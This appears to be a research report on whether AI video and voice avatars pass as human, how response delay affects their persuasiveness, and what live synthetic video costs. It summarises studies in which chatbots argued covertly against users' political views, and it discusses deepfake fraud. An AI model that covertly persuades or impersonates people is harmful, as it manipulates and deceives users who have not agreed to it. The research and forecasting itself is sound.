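Judges who cannot see or hear the other party are much worse at telling a person from an AI. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes the best-known test, by Jones and Bergen, in which 284 people each took part in eight rounds. In each round, a judge exchanges messages with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then picks the one that seems human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of its rounds when it was instructed to act like a particular kind of ordinary person (Popular AI, 2026, *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*). GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 also passed versions of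 the test.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a replication in Finnish, shows that judges have little evidence for their verdicts. The researchers had expected Finnish to be harder for the model, but in 36 games, 17 judges gave the right final verdict, 16 gave the wrong one and three could not decide.

Jones and Bergen's 73% is not on the same scale as Li and colleagues' 0.31. Jones and Bergen's judges had to choose between two candidates, so they picked the real person the other 27% of the time, whereas a judge in the speech test could call every speaker human. In both tests, though, an even score means guessing, and typed models reach it while the spoken systems of 2025 fell far short. A model can pass on wording alone, but on a call the judge can also use the voice, the face and the timing.

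Timing hardly matters in a typed test, because a person needs several seconds to read a message and type a reply. A three-second delay seems normal there, but on a video call it is about six times the normal gap between turns.

### Agents that answer late on purpose

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of delay by itself, using animated characters in virtual reality. Fifty-four participants, mostly students, talked freely with nine characters, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. A character answered after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. While the participant waited, it stood still, displayed a turning loading icon above its head with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Every participant experienced all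 nine combinations of delay and waiting behavior. They pressed a button to talk, so mistakes about whose turn it was did not affect the comparison.

When the characters stood still, participants rated those with a 6.5-second delay worse than those with a 1.5-second delay on engagement, impression, discomfort, competence and willingness to talk again. They noticed that 4.0 seconds was slower than 1.5, but none of their other ratings differed significantly between those two delays. Maslych and colleagues conclude that ratings suffer when delays exceed 4 seconds. Testing three delays isn't enough to support that claim, because ratings that worsened steadily from 1.5 seconds onwards could produce the same pattern of significant and non-significant differences.

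The experiment included no question about how human the characters seemed. The closest evidence is what participants wrote about the character they liked least, which for 33 of the 54 was one with a 6.5-second delay. Twenty of them complained that it didn't move while they waited, and one called a slow character the "most robot like". Part of the apparent effect of delay is therefore probably an effect of a motionless face, which an avatar could avoid by nodding and shifting while it waits.

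The thinking gesture and the "hmm" made waits of 4.0 and 6.5 seconds feel shorter but did not significantly improve any other rating. The loading icon improved no ratings. At 1.5 seconds, the fillers made no clear difference even to how fast the character seemed. Latency measured only up to the first "hmm" can therefore fall without improving the caller's opinion of the avatar.

### The dispute over instant chatbot replies

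Research on typed chatbots seems at first to contradict all this. Software designers traditionally held that faster is better, with guidelines of about 0.1 seconds for a response that feels immediate, 1 second for an unbroken train of thought and 10 seconds before attention drifts. Several later experiments with chatbots found that people preferred a short delay to none, because an instant reply seemed unrealistic. The usual explanation is that people apply social habits to machines, and no person could read a message and type an answer that fast. Other researchers found that slow replies confused and irritated people, who took them as a sign that the system was not responding.

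In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people work on writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o. The first word of every reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, against 6.09 at 9 seconds and 6.11 at 20, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Usefulness was highest at 9 seconds, and trust did not change with delay.

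The assistant was the same model at every delay, so the wait itself changed how people judged its answers. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, while about 20 suspected a technical fault. But all of them knew they were using a machine, and Tan and colleagues did not ask whether it seemed human.

In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 289 moments in ten videos of counselling, noting when the listener stayed silent and for how long. They then built a chatbot that pauses in similar ways. It answers a plain request for information at once, waits two or three seconds before asking about something vague, and may wait as long as 16 seconds after a painful disclosure. Twenty-five people used this chatbot to talk about career and relationship problems, and 25 others used one that always answered immediately. The chatbot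 that paused scored higher on human-likeness in both kinds of conversation, and the effects were moderate.

This is the best evidence that a delay can make a machine seem more human, but it has two weaknesses. First, besides pausing, the paced chatbot was instructed to respond differently, for example by leading a breathing exercise, and its status line read "Assistant is reflecting quietly" while the other's read "Thinking...". The researchers checked that the two chatbots wrote about similar things, but people may still have responded to the gentler wording or the label. Second, there was no third group whose chatbot paused for the same lengths of time at the wrong moments, so we can't tell whether people liked the pauses themselves or how the pauses fitted what they had written.

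### When a slow answer helps

At delays of around seven to nine seconds, the virtual characters had lost their listeners' goodwill, while the typed assistant had gained a little. The medium explains a good part of this difference. People who type are used to waiting and can look at something else in the meantime, but on a call they are face to face with the other speaker and take a silence of several seconds as an answer. Maslych and colleagues cite earlier work in which people took a wait of 4.5 to 5 seconds from an agent as a negative reply.

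The effect of a delay also depends on the task. Tan's participants wanted a slogan or advice on a friend's career change, and a longer wait suggested that more work had gone into the answer. The participants in virtual reality were returning a shirt and checking in to a hotel, and a clerk who takes six seconds to explain where the manager is does not seem thoughtful. In a persuasive call, the caller will ask both simple questions ("Is the tram free on Sundays?") and hard ones ("Why should my taxes pay for it?"), so the same two-second delay may pass for thinking after a hard question and look like a fault after a simple one.

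The effect of a pause may also depend on whether it fits what came before it. Jiang and colleagues' chatbot paused because of what the person had just written, whereas a slow avatar pauses because its software has not finished, whether the reply is "yes" or an answer about grief. The chatbot also displayed a reason for the wait, while a caller has to guess. People who misjudge the cause of a delay on a line tend to blame the other person's character.

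The findings on typed chat suggest that an avatar could wait a second or two longer before answering a hard or painful question without seeming less human, and might even seem more human. They don't justify slowing every answer. No experiment has tested these longer pauses with a face on a live call.

### Whether any system passes in late 2026

Zhang (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a test that Tavus ran on its new real-time avatar model, Griffin-Lite. Fifty-four people each had a one-minute video call without knowing who or what was at the other end, and 26 of them (48%) took the avatar for a real person. In the same procedure, 2.4% took Tavus's previous system for a real person.

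The 2.4% is fairly close to the rate in the calls that Barrington and colleagues recorded, where nine of 200 callers (4.5%) said they took more than a minute to realise they were talking to an avatar or never realised. Two quite different ways of asking gave low single-digit rates for the older avatars, so the leading question in the Barrington study probably did not distort the result much.

Tavus calls 48% a pass, but whether it is one depends on the standard. The rate is just below the 0.5 that Li and colleagues required, but with 54 callers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 61%, so the result is consistent with guessing. There is also no pass rate for real people in the same one-minute calls to compare it with. Griffin-Lite is still far from matching real people if callers took them for human 87% of the time, as the English-speaking judges did in the speech test, but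 it is close if suspicious callers accepted only 60% of them.

Griffin-Lite also answers more slowly than a person. On VideoFDB, a test of live video conversation, it came close to real people on the quality of its behaviour, and its main remaining weakness was response speed. It still convinced 26 of 54 people that it was human, so an avatar does not need to answer as fast as a person to reach that pass rate in a one-minute call. A longer delay, perhaps three seconds or eight, might still stop people from taking an avatar for human, but Zhang gives no delay in seconds that would help estimate that limit.

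Tavus has so far given only a small group of trusted testers access to Griffin-Lite because people too easily mistake it for a human. The company is building in a compulsory disclosure, which European law requires of AI systems that talk to people.

Voice-only systems have also changed since Li and colleagues tested them. *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* (Croucher, 2026) describes how Block's voice model Dessa, which appeared in October 2026, sighs, giggles and stumbles because it learned only from recorded human conversation. The 2025 voices lacked these features. However, Block chose the published demonstrations by hand, so they cannot be used to estimate a pass rate.

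Some other systems now answer at human speed. *People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) placed voice systems in the middle of 176 real conversations and compared what they did with what the person had done. After the end of a turn, GPT Realtime began speaking in a median of 0.5 seconds, Grok in 0.9 and Gemini in 1.7. These figures leave out endpointing, because the researchers told the three systems when the turn had ended. GPT Realtime and Gemini both talked for more than three times as long as the person had at the same point. Nobody rated how human the replies sounded, but answers that long may well make a voice seem less human even when it responds in half a second.

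### A rough response curve

No experiment has measured how often an avatar passes as human at several delays. Any estimate of how quickly that rate changes with delay has to rely on ratings of something else, and the best available come from virtual reality.

Suppose that each caller forms an impression of how human the avatar seems, that impressions vary from caller to caller along a bell curve, and that a caller says "human" when the impression is good enough. Then

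pass rate = Φ(q − b × delay)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets, q stands for the quality of everything other than delay, and b is how far the impression falls, in standard deviations, for each extra second.

Maslych and colleagues found that delay accounted for between 2% (discomfort) and 13% (good impression) of the variation in ratings. If the ratings fell evenly from 1.5 to 6.5 seconds, those shares imply a total drop of 0.3 to 0.9 standard deviations, so b is roughly 0.07 to 0.17 per second. The table applies this to two avatars. Half of callers would take the better one for a person at a delay of 1.5 seconds, which is about where Griffin-Lite may be. One in 20 would take the other for a person, as with the older avatars.

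| Delay | Better avatar | Older avatar | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 s | same as 0.5 s | same as 0.5 s | Guessed. Instant replies seem unrealistic in text, but nobody has tested this with a face |
| 0.5 s | 53–57% | 6–7% | Guessed, by extending the slope below the shortest delay in the experiment |
| 1.5 s | 50% | 5% | Assumed as the starting point |
| 4.0 s | 34–43% | 2–3% | Slope measured on ratings of virtual characters, conversion to a pass rate guessed |
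| 6.5 s | 20–36% | 1–2% | As for 4.0 s |
| Over 10 s | near zero | near zero | Guessed. Callers will probably think that the call has failed |

Cutting a second from the delay convinces one or two more callers in a hundred that the older avatar is human, and three to seven more for the better avatar. Delay matters more as the face and voice improve, so a forecaster who saw no effect of delay in 2025 should not assume there will be none in 2027. Even so, three to seven points is much less than the 46 Tavus gained between two versions of its system, although that gain reflects better turn-taking as well as a better face.

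The curve could be wrong because it relies on virtual reality ratings of impression and competence, which may not follow humanness at all. The bell-curve step also treats the spread of one person's ratings as the spread between callers, which probably makes the slope too steep. But the curve may be too flat between 0.6 and 1.5 seconds, where listeners begin to hear reluctance in a human pause and the experiment had no data. The values apply to ordinary answers. For a hard question, the decline probably starts a second or two later, though that is also a guess. Fillers do not shift the curve because they improved only how fast the characters seemed.

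Replacing the guesses with measurements would take a large experiment. Researchers would test the same avatar at delays of, say, 0.5, 1.5 and 4 seconds, test real people with the same delays, and ask callers whether they were talking to a person before anyone learns the answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain from cutting the delay from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds, they would need about 800 callers at each delay if the gain is seven percentage points, and more than 4,000 if it is three. A test with 54 callers, like Tavus's, is too small to reliably detect either gain.

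## Estimate how much delay, voice and face change persuasion

Typed conversations already change people's minds, so they are the baseline for judging an avatar. An avatar's voice and face could increase this effect, but delayed answers could reduce it.

### What text does on its own

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers had 76,977 UK adults chat by text with one of 19 language models, which argued for one side of a political issue. People rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. GPT-4.5 moved opinion 10.5 points relative to the control group. A single 200-word message from the same model moved it 6.9 points, so about a third of the effect came from the exchange. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

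Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations, without telling people which they were talking to. The humans included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for changing minds. Relative to a control chat on a neutral topic, the models moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, the canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online workers by 4.7.

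The models also had an advantage in raising donations. After a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 about Save the Children, people gave away 21 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by less than 7 points. The effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

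The same study tested timing, but it changed message length at the same time, so it can't show how much delay alone reduces persuasion. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words and started in under a second. The researchers slowed some of the models to 92 seconds and cut their replies to about 55 words. This reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points and erased their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the loss to the models giving less information. The slowed models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across 13 groups of persuaders the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect.

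The slowed models moved opinion by nearly 10 points even though people waited a minute and a half for each reply. Persuasion therefore does not always require replies at the speed of human conversation. It could still require them on a video call, where 90 seconds of silence would suggest that the connection had dropped.

Seeming human didn't explain the models' success either. People rated the slowed models 7.5 points more human-like than the fast ones on a 100-point scale, but the slowed models were less persuasive. So a low rate of passing as human is a poor reason to expect weak persuasion in an argument about policy.

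### What a voice adds

If information accounts for most of the persuasion, speech is at a disadvantage because people read faster than an avatar talks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' typed conversations, the models delivered about 1,900 words in 14 minutes. Suppose each exchange in a 14-minute call consists of 15 seconds of avatar speech, 10 seconds of caller speech, a half-second gap before the caller answers, and the avatar's response latency. If the avatar responds in 0.5 seconds and speaks about 153 words a minute, the rate of the commercial avatars in Barrington and colleagues' calls, it says a little over 1,200 words.

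A rough formula can turn words into persuasion. The fast models made 37 claims and had an effect of 13.9 points, and the slowed models made 12 claims and had an effect of about 9.7. A logarithmic line through those two results gives

persuasive effect = 13.9 − 3.7 × ln(37 / number of claims)

| | Typed chat | Avatar answering in 0.5 s | Avatar answering in 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the persuader | 1,900 | 1,240 | 1,130 |
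| Claims, at the typed rate | 37 | 24 | 22 |
| Persuasive effect | 13.9 points | 12.3 points | 12.0 points |

By this estimate, moving from text to speech reduces persuasion by about 1.6 points, and an extra 2.5 seconds of delay reduces it by only 0.3. Both figures could be too high, because the slowed models made nearly twice as many claims per hundred words as the fast ones, and a talking avatar could do the same. The line's estimate of the effect of claims also includes any effect of the 92-second waits themselves. The estimate assumes that speech has no advantages of its own, which only experiments with voices can check.

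In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues describe what they believe is the first large experiment on opinion change in live spoken conversation with a model that takes a side. They asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on an 11-point scale. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and could interrupt it, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers assigned the model one of the two positions or none, and never told it to persuade. Each assigned position moved people toward it, and "not far enough" had the larger effect. The model with no assigned position also moved people toward "not far enough".

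That system was a cascaded pipeline, with GPT-4o writing the replies and a separate model speaking them. Runway's comparable voice agent took a median of 1.4 seconds to respond, so Frantzi and colleagues' participants probably waited about a second longer than they would have for a person. They still changed their minds, which is evidence against the idea that a delay of one or two seconds prevents persuasion. The experiment had no typed version, so it cannot show whether the voice helped.

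Direct comparisons of voice and text are few and small. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people exchanged spoken clips of up to 30 seconds with a model while reading a transcript. Their beliefs shifted more than those of a control group, as did the beliefs of people who typed. The experiment shows that a model can persuade people by voice, but the audio group was too small to compare voice with text reliably.

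In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera. They liked the brand more after hearing a voice that stressed words according to what the listener already knew than after reading text. The researchers attributed this to the agent seeming more human and more personal, and they think synthetic speech has to reach a certain quality before it helps. Earlier experiments comparing text and voice agents had mixed results, possibly because many used worse voices.

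*The Sound of Persuasion* found that AI agents with male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, although female voices did worse when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes. Researchers at Brigham Young University had 4,300 people talk by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents used the same instructions but had a randomly assigned male or female voice. In shopping, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that voice assistants were better at persuading people to buy when they had a positive or neutral tone, and when they had a middle-aged male or younger female voice.

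### What a face adds

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), from the MIT Media Lab, is the experiment that comes closest to testing an avatar against text. It randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk with one of four avatars about sustainable shopping, type with a chatbot about it, or do neither. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Before and after, for each of four product categories, everyone chose between two equally priced products, one of which had less packaging.

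People who talked with the unnamed woman chose 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than people who had no conversation. The chatbot's effect was 0.002. The important comparison is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because both had a neutral identity and the same facts. That difference was also 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). The other three avatars did slightly better than the unnamed woman, but the four did not differ significantly.

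Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn say they cannot tell which feature caused the difference. The avatar groups had a picture, a synthetic voice and a spoken conversation, and the chatbot group had none of these, so the face might have contributed nothing. The comparison also favours the avatars because the chatbot was a weak persuader. It kept its turns short and, apart from one comparison of refill packs, gave figures only when someone asked, whereas the models in the large UK studies argued with as much information as they could. An avatar that beats a chatbot with no effect might still be less persuasive than a chatbot that moves opinion 13 points.

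The advantage was also narrow. Avatars did no better than the control at increasing willingness to donate or to share climate information, and the unnamed woman did not beat the chatbot on environmental attitudes. The product choices were hypothetical. About two months later, 287 people came back, some of them after another round of conversations. Only those who had talked with the whale still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group.

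The pictures were deliberately stylised to avoid the discomfort that nearly human faces can cause, so the experiment can't show what effect a photographic face would have on a video call. It does show that an avatar, such as a whale, can affect choices without being mistaken for a person.

A realistic avatar sometimes persuades people less than a real presenter does. In *The detachment of responsibility*, Wang, Wu and Ni (2026) showed 211 Chinese adults a short video urging them to get screened for pancreatic cancer. Some saw a man deliver the message, and others saw an AI avatar of him. Intention to get screened averaged 5.80 out of 7 among those who saw the man and 5.44 among those who saw the avatar, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation.

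Viewers thought the avatar was less responsible for what it said, and this explained the gap better than anything else the researchers tested. The avatar's perceived naturalness did not explain it. Perceived responsibility fell more when the presenter appeared as a doctor than as a blogger. All the avatar videos carried a label saying that AI had generated them, as Chinese rules require, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the avatar and the label. The videos were recorded, so they had no response delay. If low perceived responsibility is the problem, faster answers will not solve it.

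Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies that also suggest modest gains from a face. Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. Santoro and colleagues (2025) tested video conversations between people and found that attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make them more persuasive. For turn-taking, this suggests that improving an avatar's nods and the timing of its "mm-hm"s won't change more minds. Bad listening could still reduce persuasion, since even the ordinary listeners in that study were people, who don't freeze or start talking during half of the other person's pauses.

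### The missing experiment on delay

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies how quickly a live voice or video agent responds and then measures what people believe or do. The ClueCon conference talk *Latency and the Illusion of Listening* describes comparing five versions of one voice bot with different delays, but it deals with trust, comfort and believability, not whether anyone changed their mind.

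The nearest substitute is a master's thesis from RWTH Aachen University, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026). In it, 34 people read 100 factual questions aloud to a simulated voice assistant, which answered in a synthetic voice after either 0.4 or 6 seconds. The participants knew that half of the answers were wrong and had to decide, under a time limit, whether they believed each one.

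Participants believed about 69% of the answers after the short delay and 67% after the long one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the loss, calculated from the thesis's test statistic, runs from about −1 to 6 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect or a modest one. The experiment rules out a sharp drop in belief at six seconds for this task. Participants noticed the changing speed, but most said it had little or no influence on them.

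These results may not apply to a persuasive call, because the answers were scripted, three quarters of the listeners said it didn't feel like a real conversation, and deciding whether Jupiter has the shortest day is different from giving up an opinion on taxes. Lavnikevich also ran a typed version with 36 people, where a delay seemed to help answers to hard questions and hurt answers to easy ones, but this could easily be chance.

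*Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) describes how Intercom added 5 to 20 seconds of delay to a tenth of customers' typed conversations with its support chatbot. Positive feedback rose by up to 0.4 percentage points, and satisfaction scores showed no clear change. The share of conversations that Intercom counted as resolved rose by up to 2 points, but Tabacof attributes most of this to customers who stopped replying. Intercom could count those customers as satisfied, but a persuasion campaign would have to count them as lost.

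The missing experiment would have the same avatar answer after 0.5, 1.5 or 3 seconds and compare each version with a control group. If the longest delay reduced a 12-point effect by a tenth, detecting the loss with 80% probability would take about 2,500 callers per delay, even after adjusting for first ratings as before. An experiment that large would be feasible, since the UK text studies recruited far more people. The researchers should also record who hangs up, because a survey of only those who finish the call would miss them.

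### How a late answer could weaken persuasion

Without a direct test, a forecaster has to estimate the effect through intermediate steps. The usual argument depends on two claims both being true, that a late answer makes the avatar seem less present or less trustworthy, and that people are harder to persuade when they don't trust the speaker.

The evidence for the first step is reasonable in spoken conversation. Listeners felt that people were less connected when the gaps in their conversation were longer, and ratings of virtual characters fell by 0.07 to 0.17 standard deviations for each extra second of delay. The step did not hold in Tan and colleagues' typed-chat experiment, where trust did not change between delays of 2 and 20 seconds.

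The second step is much less certain. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separated emotional trust, roughly feeling comfortable with the AI, from trust in its competence. People's views shifted about 0.20 standard deviations more when trust in competence was one standard deviation higher, but 0.20 less when emotional trust was one standard deviation higher. If a delay lowers both kinds of trust by the same amount, the two effects cancel. These are associations, and neither warmth nor personal context, the two things the study varied, had a significant effect on trust.

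Other experiments also find that people's opinion of a speaker does not always predict how much the speaker persuades them. The MIT participants gave the unnamed woman and the chatbot the same average credibility, 4.69 out of 7, although only the woman changed their choices. In the spoken conversations about feminism, the model flattered and accommodated almost everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. There were two exceptions. The presenter's perceived responsibility was associated with the intention to act in the cancer-screening videos, and seeming human was associated with liking the brand in the camera experiment.

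Answering after 3 seconds instead of 0.5 would lower the caller's impression by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Multiplying that by the link of 0.20 from impression to persuasion gives a loss in persuasion of 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations. One persuasive chat in a 2026 field experiment moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, so the loss would be between a tenth and a quarter of that effect. If the two kinds of trust cancel out, the loss is close to zero.

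| How a 3-second answer could persuade less than a 0.5-second one | Share of the effect lost | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer words fit into the call | About 3% | Claims may not be what persuades |
| The caller thinks less of the avatar | 0 to 25% | Based on virtual characters and on associations |
| The caller hangs up | Unknown | Nearly all the participants were paid to stay |

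A reasonable estimate is that delay reduces persuasion by about a tenth among callers who stay on the line. Several other choices an operator makes would then matter more than delay. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, roughly three times the estimated loss from delay.

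Delay could still block persuasion outright only by making people hang up. Barrington and colleagues' callers tolerated an average wait of 3.79 seconds for at least ten minutes, but they were paid. Someone who answers an unexpected call has no such incentive to stay on the line.

### Getting people into the conversation

Almost every effect so far comes from people who agreed to take part in a study, and an experiment published in November 2026 shows how much that matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. After four weeks, the chatbot began quietly arguing against some randomly chosen users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Other users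 had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

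Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that steered people toward economic topics. Adjusting for who received the message doubles the covert effect to 0.068, which is less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The rest of the gap is probably because the covert conversations contained less about basic income, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open one. Velez and colleagues also found that users who received more of the covert messages did not change their views more.

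So the scarce thing was a sustained conversation about the subject, and getting one depends mostly on whether people want it. An avatar call has an advantage here, because anyone who joins a video call about a tram line has already agreed to talk about it, but people still have to join. If a campaign invites a million people and 2% accept, it can make up for a slow avatar that loses a tenth of its effect by raising acceptance to just over 2.2%. No experiment described here measured whether showing a face makes people more or less likely to accept the call, and that effect could easily matter more than anything the face does during the call.

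Users in the covert group were also more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. An operator with many repeat callers would have to consider this.

### Opinions, sales, relationships and fraud

The estimates above are mostly about opinions on policy, and they transfer badly to other kinds of persuasion. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade people to sign real petitions and donate to the organisations behind them. In the larger of their two experiments, a conversation raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the two effects were barely correlated (0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other).

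Giving people information was the best way to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised them by 16 points. The AI changed the opinions of people who disagreed and mobilised people who already agreed. An estimate of the harm from delay based on how many claims the AI makes therefore doesn't apply to petitions or donations. If a call to action depends less on information, lost speaking time should matter less, and the caller's impression of the speaker might matter more. Nobody has tested either guess.

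The best evidence that voices and faces help persuasion comes from selling, as with the camera and the low-packaging products. Delay probably also does the most harm in selling. Shoppers often ask short factual questions, where a pause is least likely to be taken for thinking, and real customers who get bored can go to another shop. A sales avatar might therefore need to respond faster than one that argues about policy.

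The evidence is thinnest on relationships. People who talk to the same avatar every week would learn its pace, and long gaps are less awkward between friends than between strangers. Delay may therefore matter less as a relationship develops, but no study has followed avatar callers for long enough to check. Familiarity by itself did not make the field experiment's chatbot strongly persuasive. After four weeks, users' trust in it had risen only from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Those who trusted it moved a little more under covert persuasion (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could be due to chance.

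The best-known case of impersonation fraud suggests that timing matters less in such fraud than might be expected, given that the request depends on who seems to be making it. In early 2024, Hong Kong police said that an employee of a multinational company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup, had transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were fake.

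According to press reports of the police account, the fraudsters had prepared the fake participants in advance from existing footage. They asked the employee for a self-introduction, but then the figures on screen mostly gave instructions, and the meeting ended abruptly. The fraudsters followed up by message, email and one-to-one video calls. It is unclear how much conversation those calls involved, so the case doesn't prove that the fraud needed no live exchange. But the meeting itself needed very little, and it worked even though the technology could not have answered a question. Response delay didn't limit the meeting because the fraudsters had set it up so that nobody expected a conversation.

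The failed cases would not have succeeded with faster answers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, which the target stopped by asking for something only the real executive would know. In Japan, a suspected deepfake job applicant withdrew when the employer required attendance in person. The paper argues that a defence should be judged by whether it prevents the harmful action, since spotting the fake too late doesn't help.

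A live avatar with good timing would remove one warning sign of fraud, a person on screen who never quite answers. Calling the real person back on a known number would still expose the fake. Forecasters should therefore expect some harm from fraud before avatars reach human timing, and should track how often companies verify identities at least as closely as they track how fast avatars respond.

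## Work out what a minute of synthetic video costs

A synthetic face probably adds little to an argument about policy and more to a sale, so its price largely decides whether an operator uses one. In late 2026, the face alone costs about 1 to 22 cents a minute at list prices, and a complete avatar call costs roughly 10 to 35 cents a minute. Much of that variation comes from how the software draws the face.

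*Vidu S1* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many people can watch the same recorded video, so a clip that costs a dollar to generate costs a cent per viewer once 100 people have seen it. A live call can't be reused for other viewers, so the operator pays for every minute of every conversation.

### How the software draws the face

The cheapest method builds a 3D head once and then moves it. In one version, Gaussian splatting, the head is a cloud of small, soft, coloured blobs. The software makes the avatar speak by shifting the blobs and redrawing them, which graphics chips do very quickly. *High Fidelity Mobile Avatars with Pruned Local Blendshapes* (Zhan, 2026) presents avatars that reach 120 frames per second at 2K resolution on mobile devices. At that speed the caller's own phone could draw the face, and the operator would send only the voice and movement instructions.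 SpatialReal's *Human Presence. Real* advertises avatars at 0.9 cents a minute, without the cost of video streaming.

The drawback is that the head moves only in ways that the 3D model allows. *VASA-3D*, which describes a way to build such a head from a single portrait, lists two common complaints about earlier methods, that they miss subtle expressions and that most need video of the person. Kamath, in *Real-Time AI Avatar Models Compared*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that reviewers of the avatar company Simli, which uses Gaussian splatting, keep criticising how its avatars look when silent, with eyes that move in circles and a head that turns mechanically.

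AVTR-1, which bends a still portrait, costs a little more. It changes only the brows, eyes, mouth and head rotation, then pastes the face back into the original picture. The avatar can talk, frown and turn its head, but it can't lean towards the caller or hold up a leaflet. The model is small enough that Kravtsov and colleagues trained it on a single chip in about 35 hours.

Video diffusion is the flexible, expensive method. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains, and every step is a full run of a large network. Primas (2026), technical head of the avatar company LemonSlice, says in the talk *Voice agents with Realtime Video* that a recorded clip can use about 30 steps. The model can also work on the whole recorded clip at once, so the first second can take account of the last. It can't do this on a call, because the last second depends on words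 that nobody has spoken yet.

Two changes let diffusion models generate video live. The model learns to generate video in order, using only what came before, and a second round of training cuts the number of steps. LemonSlice went from 30 steps to one. Vidu S1, a model by Zhang and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the company Shengshu, uses three steps. They first trained a model on whole clips, then restricted it to using only earlier video, and finally trained a fast version to match the slow one.

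When video is generated in order, each piece builds on earlier ones, so small errors grow. Zhang and colleagues limit this by keeping two versions of the recent video. The early steps use a slightly noisy version, which carries the movement but hides fine flaws, and the last step uses a clean one to restore detail. Primas describes an avatar of Theodore Roosevelt that runs for eight hours without a reset. Vidu S1 also uses a fixed-length window of past video, so the tenth minute of a call takes no more computing than the first.

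In return, the operator gets an avatar that can do almost anything a video can show. Vidu S1 gives a thumbs-up when told to, and LemonSlice can change an avatar's clothes in the middle of a call. But callers may not care much about what the avatar can show. Kamath cites a blind comparison with 178 participants in which responsiveness predicted the overall rating better than visual quality did. This correlation between ratings doesn't show that spending on visual quality is wasted, but it is a reason to doubt that the most expensive avatar is the most persuasive.

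### Keeping up and starting quickly

The software behind a live avatar must generate frames at least as fast as they play, and it must produce the first frames of a reply soon after it receives the speech. StreamDiffusionV2 meets the first requirement but not the second, because its estimated delay is 2.2 seconds.

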